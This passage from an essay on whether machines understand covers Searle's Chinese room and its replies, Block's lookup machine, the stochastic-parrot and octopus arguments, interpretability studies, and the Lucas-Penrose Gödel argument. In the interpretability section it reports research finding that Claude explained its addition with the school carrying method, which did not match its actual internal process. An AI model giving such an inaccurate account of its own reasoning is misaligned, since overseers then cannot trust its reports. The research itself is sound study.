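This last step is weak, because a part of someone can do what the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) also holds that the man's lack of understanding does not imply the system's, but it argues on other grounds that a purely syntactic system has no understanding.

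The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone the running program has created, with different memories and opinions, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about that person. In 1980 Searle had already rejected the idea of a second subsystem in his head that understands Chinese. He said that such a subsystem would know only that one squiggle follows another, but that is the point in dispute. He was right, though, that his critics needed a reason to believe in it beyond the correct answers, since the argument is about whether correct answers are enough.

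**The robot reply.** Put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to real things.

Searle remarked that anyone who says a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

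Jerry Fodor, who thought that suitable connections to the world could give symbols meaning, objected that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection. The failure of one connection does not show that all of them fail. On theories like Fodor's, a state inside the robot could be about hamburgers because hamburgers reliably cause it, whether or not anyone inside knows this.

In the **brain-simulator reply**, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how the speaker could.

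Searle answered by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand. He argued that, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, simulating the pattern of firings doesn't reproduce the brain's power to cause mental states.

The comparison with a storm settles little, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is like a storm, which a simulation does not produce, or like a calculation, which it does. The example of the pipes also brings back the argument of Leibniz's mill. Searle's report that he personally doesn't understand now adds little support, and the argument depends on the reader sharing his feeling that plumbing cannot understand.

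Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, the person would probably go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. That isn't contradictory, but Searle would have to explain when and why the meaning stops.

### The argument from syntax to semantics

In 1984 Searle put his case more formally. *Syntax* here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and *semantics* means what the symbols are about.

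1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The Chinese room is meant to establish the premise that syntax is not enough for meaning, so any weakness in the thought experiment weakens its support for that premise. But there is a separate reason to believe the premise, because the same formal pattern can have more than one meaning. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if high voltage stands for "false". The pattern of voltages alone doesn't determine which function the circuit computes.

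Many of Searle's critics accept this about patterns on paper but deny that it applies to a running computer, a physical machine whose states cause one another and may be connected to the outside world. David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could answer that baking adds flour and heat, and ask what running a program adds. His critics say that running a program adds causal connections, although they disagree about which ones matter. Fodor emphasized connections with the world, while Rapaport has long argued that a rich enough network of links among the symbols can amount to understanding.

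Searle's later views made his argument harder to defend. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes his remark that "the syntactical interpretation requires a semantics", meaning that marks count as symbols only relative to some meaning. By then he also held that computation exists only relative to an observer, who could find a word-processing program in the molecules of a wall. His critics answered that a wall, unlike a computer, would not have gone through the right steps if the input had been different. But if Searle was right, a computer is no more purely syntactic in itself than a brain is. It is a physical object that people describe in terms of syntax, and the argument from syntax does not settle what its physical processes can produce.

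### How long one word would take

Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing it with Douglas Hofstadter. He meant that the story leaves people strongly convinced of something it doesn't prove. Most people picture a man with a rule book and a few slips of paper. Searle had Schank's program in mind, which could produce a sentence or two about restaurants, but his conclusion also covers programs that could hold any conversation.

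A rough estimate shows how misleading the picture is for a large language model. Suppose that:

- the model has 100 billion parameters and uses each of them once for every token;
- each use takes one multiplication and one addition, and a person with pencil and paper does the pair in ten seconds;
- a token is about three quarters of a word;
- the person never sleeps.

One token then takes a trillion seconds, or about 32,000 years, and one word takes about 42,000 years. The person would first have to work through the question, which would add more than 800,000 years if it were twenty words long. At 500 numbers to a page, the parameters alone would fill 200 million pages, all of which Searle would have to memorise for his answer to the systems reply.

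Dennett thought that slowness matters in itself, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

Size and speed are stronger reasons to distrust the intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly and are far too weak to see. People who see no understanding in a man shuffling paper may be making a similar mistake. This doesn't show that the room understands, and Searle could fairly reply that after 42,000 years of arithmetic he still wouldn't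 know any Chinese, though his critics never said he would.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that is much easier to dismiss. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which the machine's side is sensible. They might model its replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the person responds, it searches again using everything typed so far.

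Block's machine would pass any one-hour typed test, but he held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's conclusion differs from Searle's. Block thought a machine with its own abilities to learn and solve problems could be intelligent, and that the intelligence would then belong to the machine rather than its designers. He was also one of the first to argue for the systems reply.

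Block's machine is logically possible but impossible in practice. Its stored list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each additional bit of typed information doubles the number of possibilities. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) put the capacity of the observable universe at about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. Even that would cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or roughly 140 words of English, which take less than a minute to say. Any physical machine that reliably passes longer tests must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

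Some of Searle's critics reply that his story makes people imagine something like a giant table, whereas a program small enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason, as one expects of a mind. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, found this reply "extremely interesting" but was reluctant to endorse it. The reply implies that a compact machine could be conscious *because* it is compact, while a larger machine with identical behaviour is not conscious.

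The reply does stop people from using the stupidity of a table as evidence about all programs. But it does not refute Searle, because his rule book could contain any program. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) calls the room impossible because its table would be too large, but Searle does not say in his text that the rules are a table.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that because people outside the room can ask for the sum of any two numbers, a finite book cannot list all the sums and must contain a general method of addition. The same goes for other open-ended subjects. This is convincing, and it makes "merely following rules" sound less dismissive, since the rules contain a good deal of general knowledge. Choi also rejects Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for meaning, at least for subjects where correct answers can be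 specified. But this depends on defining meaning as the selection and ordering of functions that produce correct outputs. Searle, who granted from the beginning that the outputs were correct, would not accept that definition.

### Incredulity and argument

Someone who says "I cannot imagine how this machine could understand" is describing their own imagination. To show that this kind of process cannot produce understanding, they need to identify some feature of the process and explain why it rules understanding out. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The aliens are sincere, but their failure to imagine how humans could think is not evidence about humans.

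Searle relies partly on incredulity. He finds it hard to see how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could think that a man together with bits of paper understands Chinese. He also calls it absurd to think that a man together with water pipes understands it, and says that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff". Yet he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have minds and that only experience could tell us, so he needs a reason for being certain about the pipes.

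Searle does give a reason for his conclusion, which is that a program specifies only operations on shapes, and someone can carry out all of these without learning what the shapes mean. The circuit that can be read as computing either "and" or "or" gives this premise some independent support. Together they make a good case that a formal description does not settle what symbols mean. To conclude that no machine understands *by virtue of* running a program, Searle also has to rule out understanding in the system as a whole, and he does so largely by appealing to how implausible he finds it. His argument is therefore not the proof he thought it was, though it is stronger than his harshest critics allow.

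### Perfect answers with no understanding

The Chinese room supports a claim about an inner property, understanding, so no machine's success at a task can refute it. Paul Thagard wrote in 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted it, but Searle never denied that a computer could control a car.

For the same reason, nobody can use the argument to predict that machines will fail. That prediction would also need the premise that good performance requires understanding, and the story of the room depends on that premise being false. People have drawn predictions from Searle's paper, but only by using his remarks about particular programs or adding premises of their own.

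Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, that it didn't truly understand meaning. The entry treats the inconsistency as a sign that such systems are "not there yet". But the model had learned from text that includes discussions of Searle, and its makers had trained it further in how to answer people, so neither answer is good evidence of whether it understands.

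Immunity to evidence limits what an argument can be used for. If a model that understands nothing could still diagnose illnesses better than doctors, then knowing that it understands nothing doesn't help a patient decide whether to trust its diagnosis.

### Whether understanding has to be conscious

In 2010 Searle summarised his argument as showing that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. The 1980 paper was mainly about understanding and intentionality, and according to the Stanford entry, the paper's argument does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness. Someone could think that a program produces understanding without any experience, or that a robot has experiences like a dog's but understands no language.

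Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, suggest that this question is behind much of the disagreement about language models. They imagine a chatbot called Z whose code and parameters are public. It only performs mathematical operations, seems to have no experiences, and excels at every language test that anyone will ever devise. People who say that Z understands mean *functional understanding*, which is doing a task at least as well as a human expert. People who say that it doesn't mean *conscious understanding*, which requires both that level of performance and subjective experience.

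These definitions leave out positions like Block's, which hold that the inner workings matter but may not have to be conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that a machine relying on memorised text or superficial patterns would fail some test, so Z cannot be such a machine. This reply addresses the lookup table, but not the case of two programs that both pass every test and work in very different ways.

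One reason to require consciousness for understanding is that what Searle has in English and lacks in Chinese seems, from the inside, to be partly an experience of grasping what the words mean. But people say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first settling what toddlers and dogs experience. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical person who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly answers 12, while having the conscious experience of hearing and understanding "10 and 14". If it makes sense to say that this person understood the question, their understanding did not depend on that experience. Dennett made a related objection, accusing Searle of confusing whether a state can mean something with whether anyone is conscious of that meaning.

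People who think that understanding must be conscious will want evidence about consciousness, which better test scores don't provide. Others may think performance settles the question, or may want to know how the model works.

### The argument applied to language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand, and traces the sceptical case from Searle through two later thought experiments. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only through other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of the people. Bender and Koller concluded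 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

Unlike Searle's room, Bender and Koller's octopus can't answer every question. It has nothing useful to say when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller were therefore also making a claim about capability, which can be tested, unlike Searle's argument. That claim has failed, because current models can give sensible advice about improvised weapons and about many situations that their training text doesn't describe. The claim about an inner property survives, because someone can still say that the advice means nothing to the model.

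Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, write that Searle's argument "still stands strong" and add one of their own. To assert something sincerely, a speaker has to judge that it is true, and this judgement draws on evidence about the world and on the speaker's own beliefs and preferences. They argue that ChatGPT has no such evidence, beliefs or preferences, so it can only mimic the judgement. Their argument is more than incredulity because they identify something specific that is missing. But it is harder to claim that such systems have no contact with reality when models take in images, search the web and run programs to check their answers. They also say that a machine lacks the capacity for judgement "by definition", because it is inanimate and lacks language. If this is true by definition, the argument about evidence is unnecessary, and no discovery about machines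 could affect the conclusion.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rests on two premises. The first is that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them. The second is that models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. A critic has to engage with theories of meaning, because neither premise is about how odd it would be for a machine to mean something. One could reject the first premise by holding that words keep their public meaning no matter what produces them, as a sentence on a printed sign seems to. The obvious reply is that a person intended the sign to have that meaning. One could reject the second by giving an account of intention that a model satisfies, perhaps supported by evidence from inside models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things from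 the outputs even if their argument is sound.

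## The claim that language models only predict words

Many people dismiss language models by naming what they supposedly are. A model is "just autocomplete", "just statistics" or "just a parrot", so of course it understands nothing. The form is:

1. The system is just X.
2. X does not understand.
3. So the system does not understand.

One argument that language models lack understanding has two premises: language models are autocomplete, and autocomplete doesn't understand anything. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If "autocomplete" means anything that works this way, the first premise is true, but the second isn't obvious and needs an argument. If it means the feature that suggests words on an old phone, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because language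 models can write working software and that feature can't. The argument sounds convincing when people use the broad meaning in the first premise and the narrow meaning in the second.

### Complaints about "just"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, called this way of arguing "Justaism". He complained that people go straight from "it's just a next-token predictor" to the conclusion that AI could never take over from humanity, and so confuse whether AIs truly think with what they will be able to do. A commenter on his blog had written that GPT only *seems* to interpret sentences and to learn. Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilization. This is a good answer to someone who thinks such a machine cannot have large effects, but it doesn't address the view that the machine could have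 those effects without understanding anything.

The word "just" also suggests that a system with a simple goal must be simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply with the deliberately silly comparison that people are "just next-child producers", because evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. Since people also do physics and write novels, a simple objective can produce a complicated system. The comparison doesn't show that predicting text can do the same, and Hussain and colleagues make no positive case that models think. They exempt from their criticism critics like Searle, who say what is missing and why.

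Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a person is a predictor of the next sensation at the same levels of description where an AI is a next-token predictor, and that both are something more at other levels. The claim about people depends on theories that treat the brain as a prediction machine, which are influential but not established. The claim that AIs are something more needs evidence about what goes on inside models, because two systems can have similar goals and achieve them very differently.

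### The training rule and what the network learns

In the first stage of training, each adjustment of the parameters makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. This rule doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its predictions. To continue "36 plus 59 is", the network could store the answer, produce a number that often follows such phrases, or add the numbers. There are too many possible sums to store them all, so some method of calculation would reduce the errors further, but we would have to study the network itself to learn whether it finds one, because the training rule doesn't settle this.

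Developers then train the model further. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. On programming and mathematics tasks, a program checks whether the code ran or the answer was right, and the training reinforces whatever led to success. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are now more like a chess program's ranking of moves than simply a forecast of how some writer would have continued the text.

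Hussain and colleagues conclude that it is now often false to say that models are trained only to predict the next token, although in 2025 the vast majority of the data and computation still went into that first stage of training. Some people reply that the later stages are just additions to a machine that basically predicts tokens. They may be right that most of a model's abilities come from the first stage, but knowing where the abilities came from doesn't settle how they work.

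### Form and communicative intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), had a much better argument than "it's just autocomplete", because they said what they thought was missing. By *form* they meant the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. By *communicative intent* they meant what a speaker wants to get across, which is usually about something outside language. They defined meaning as a relation between the two:

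M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to convey. To them, understanding an expression meant working out the intent behind it. A model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so they concluded that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islanders and replies to one while posing as the other. In one of their examples, an islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks the other how it went. The octopus can get away with answering "Cool idea, great job!", but only because the islander assumes that whoever wrote the reply knows what a coconut is.

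The argument is weakest where it moves from "the model never sees intents" to "the model cannot learn how expressions relate to them". Expressions carry information about intents, because what people write depends heavily on what they mean and on what the world is like. Text about coconuts, for example, mentions that they are hard, grow on palms and hurt when they land on someone. How much a learner can recover from such clues is an empirical question, so ruling out such learning a priori is too strong.

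Many current systems also differ from the octopus in that they can act and observe the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete". But this feedback mostly arrives as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers use it in later training. It is still unknown whether acting in this way improves a model's grasp of the words.

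### Stochastic parrots

The comparison of language models to parrots comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities. The paper defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has seen, following statistics on how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy that large models consume and the prejudices they pick up from web text.

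"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raises a practical worry about people who read meaning into fluent text. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The police might have doubted the translation if it had been obviously garbled.

Bender and colleagues gave two reasons for denying that language models understand. The first was that models did well on comprehension tests, but their scores collapsed when researchers removed accidental clues. The second was that a model's text cannot rest on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is again an inference from what a network was trained on to what it contains. Researchers can look for a model of the world inside a network,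 so part of the claim is testable.

Communicative intent is harder to test. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a sensible question about a chatbot that gives medical advice. But accountability depends on laws and promises, so a company could become accountable without changing the model's parameters, and it seems odd to say that the model's text would then start to mean something.

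The phrase "stochastic parrots" has long been a slogan. When an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* and had to add a note for readers who thought he meant it.

### Meaning as a network of relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejected the assumption that words get their meaning mainly from a link to things in the world. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although nobody can point to either. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or consist of a scent if ants ran the post. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

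According to *conceptual role theory*, which Piantadosi and Hill defend, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Their example from physics is f = m · a. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them, and most people who use it meaningfully could say little about what these things ultimately are. If the theory is right, researchers can't tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it grasps meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

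Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn these relations from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to work back from the writing to the concepts, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They count appearance and reference as parts of the meaning of some words, so they don't think text supplies everything. The octopus, for example, doesn't know what a coconut looks like. In their view, it still has part of the meaning of "coconut", as people had part of the meaning of "water" before anyone knew about H₂O.

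One objection is that a pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things, like the circuit that computes either "and" or "or". Knowing how north, south, east and west relate to one another doesn't tell anyone which way any of them points. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a similar problem on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they showed it a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the whole world, but not when they had scrambled which word went with which direction. It seems to have had the relations already and to have needed only a few examples to match them to directions in the grid. The grid was itself text, though, so a critic can say that the model only connected symbols to other symbols.

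Another reply to Bender and Koller is that reference is partly social. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that models might inherit reference from the same community through its writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, whose argument is based on intentions, reject both this reply and conceptual role theory. The dispute therefore depends on which theory of meaning is correct, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed.

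### How the field divided

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reviewed both sides shortly after ChatGPT appeared. It cites a survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of these, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

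Those who said that models understood, or soon would, relied mostly on test scores. Mitchell and Krakauer show how these scores can mislead. One test presented an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. For example, one argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the two statements were that car theft is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words like "not" were often clues to the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing.

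This is good evidence about BERT and that test. It shows that a test can measure understanding in people and something else in a machine, but not that later models rely on such clues everywhere. Mitchell and Krakauer thought human understanding relied on compact models of cause and effect, like the one astronomy gained in moving from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Newton's law of gravity. They asked whether language models form anything similar or achieve the same results through huge systems of correlations, in which case people might have to recognise a new, non-human kind of understanding.

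### Are models black boxes?

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the behaviour of language models shows they already have human-level intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objected that they had compared people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from people. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci holds that this principle explains a model's behaviour without any appeal to understanding. To establish that a machine is intelligent, one would have to find behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

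Vannacci is right that people and models are not on an equal footing, because examiners have a good idea of how people pass exams but not of how models do. The BERT result is an example of what can go wrong.

The rest of the argument is weaker. "Statistical optimization of token prediction" describes how a network got its parameters. It doesn't explain why the network answers a particular sum with 95 rather than 94, just as natural selection doesn't explain how an eye focuses. Vannacci accepts that it is hard to retrace the steps that lead to an output, but those steps are the mechanism in question. Engineers can list every multiplication a model carries out, but that list doesn't explain how the model solves a problem any more than a list of nerve firings would explain how a person does.

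It is also impossible for any machine to provide the required evidence, because a machine's workings account for everything it does. By the same standard, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had finished explaining the brain. Vannacci could reply that people are exempt because they are the original examples of intelligence. But then the conclusion about machines follows from the standard alone, and no experiment on a model could affect it.

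### What researchers have found inside networks

An early experiment used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the ones they trap. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, about 0.01 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal. They also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well on those games, so it wasn't just repeating games it had memorised.

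Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a second small network, to predict what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when they used an untrained network. They then altered the activity so that the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. The network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never arise in a real game. This last step matters most because it shows that the network used the board to predict moves, and did not merely contain information from which a probe could reconstruct it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe was enough if it was trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white.

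Othello is tiny compared with the world, and the network did not process language. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied related methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They asked it for a second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began that line, they found activity that represented "rabbit", the word the line would end with. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with activity for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". Swaps like this worked in about 70 per cent of the poems they tried.

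The same researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together these are enough to find the answer, because if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. The pathway for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to fill in the year for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1995. So the model had learned something general about digits and applied it where nobody had mentioned addition. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its account of its own method was apparently an imitation of human explanations, as the word "parrot" suggests.

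Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples show what a model can do but not how often it does it. Other researchers have since used similar interventions. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues switched off a part of a model's internal activity called the "J-space" and argued from the effects that this activity contributes to higher-order tasks.

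### Good predictions without the underlying law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the best evidence that a system can predict something well without discovering what lies behind it, which some enthusiasts deny. In 2024 they trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Vafa said that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

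In 2025, researchers trained a network on about ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found were nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Piantadosi and Hill had said that gravity can be worked out from the movements of the moon, but this network did not find it despite having far more movements to learn from.

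The network did not need the law of gravity to predict where a planet would be next. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without a law of force. The network was also trained only on orbits, whereas language models are trained on many texts that state Newton's law. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law, but it is weaker evidence about what language models have learned about physics.

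Much seems to depend on the training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in Vafa's tests, a network trained on random Othello games had a consistent picture of the game, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches a wide range of positions, most of which champions avoid. The textbook suggests that language models mostly have world models in a weak sense, meaning that researchers can read facts about the world from their internal activity. In the strong sense, a world model would also have to be consistent, affect what the system does and work in new situations. People write only about what they find worth describing, so a model trained on their writing may learn a collection of partial, somewhat inconsistent descriptions of the world rather than a single coherent one.

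### Versions of the claim that survive

A system trained on prediction can do more than string together familiar sequences. The Othello network could handle positions it could never have seen, and Claude chose a rhyme before writing the words that led up to it. These results also refute the argument that a network trained only on text cannot contain a model of anything beyond that text.

A more defensible claim about method is that learning to predict text tends to produce patchy knowledge that fails in unusual cases. The Manhattan and championship results support this for small networks with narrow data. It is uncertain how far the claim applies to the largest models, because they train on far more varied text and then on tasks that penalize some of the inconsistencies. A critic who makes this claim should specify which unusual cases will cause failures, so that others can check.

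The claim that a model's words mean nothing to it can also still be defended, but only by relying on a theory of meaning. On conceptual role theory, the experiments inside networks are direct evidence for at least partial understanding. On Bender and Koller's definition, a plan to end a line with "rabbit" isn't enough, because the plan is only about a word, and meaning requires an intention to tell a reader something. Researchers could look for such an intention, for instance by finding an internal state that represents what the reader believes and testing whether altering it changes the model's wording. If they found one, critics would have to decide whether it counts as an intention to communicate.

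## Mathematical proofs that machines must fall short

Theories of meaning are always open to dispute, so some critics have looked for a limit that nobody can argue with. They start from a theorem:

1. It is a theorem that no system of kind K can do T.
2. The machines in question are systems of kind K.
3. People can do T.
4. So these machines cannot do everything that people can.

The theorem is usually sound. The trouble tends to come from the premise connecting its idealised system to machines that someone could build, or from the assumption that people are exempt from the limits it establishes. The theorem proves neither, but a reader who has just followed a difficult proof may not notice that.

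### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A *formal system* is a definite set of starting statements (axioms) and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "This statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because it can check proofs. That would contradict G, so a consistent system never proves G. G is therefore true, since it amounts to the statement that it has no proof in the system.

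In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher John Lucas (1961) used this to argue that the mind is not a machine. He reasoned that a machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, which could be written down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. Whatever the machine can assert about arithmetic would then correspond to what the system can prove. So the machine cannot assert its own G, although a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true. Adding G as a new axiom produces a different machine with a different G. A routine that goes on adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because the machine with that routine also has its own G.

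Lucas did not expect this to limit machines much. He thought they could simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour and would often outdo people, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is "rather niggling". He was arguing against the view that some machine is a complete model of a mind.

Turing had already responded to the argument in 1950, using a result of his own. For any computer that has to answer yes or no, there is some machine for which it will either wrongly answer whether that machine will ever output "yes" or never answer at all. Turing accepted that every particular machine has such a limit, but pointed out that people had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. He added that people also get many questions wrong, and that finding a question one machine cannot answer correctly does not make a person superior to all machines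 at once.

Lucas had a good answer to this last point. Anyone who thinks that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas only needs to find a fault in that one. But he still had to show that people can always see that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if Lucas is the machine, he can't know that G is true unless he has some way of knowing his own consistency that the machine lacks.

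The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the argument does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people are not prepared to say anything at all. When they notice a contradiction, they withdraw something, so he said their inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. That may be a good reason to assume it, but we might still be inconsistent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which is close to common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction.

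Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that nobody can construct G for a machine without understanding its program thoroughly, and that the program of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him write down G, but he would still have to know that an enormous program was consistent. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, while Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, yet nobody would conclude from this that his mind is of a different kind from theirs.

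The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
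4. But F′ cannot prove that statement, and if I am F, then F′ can establish everything that I can. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

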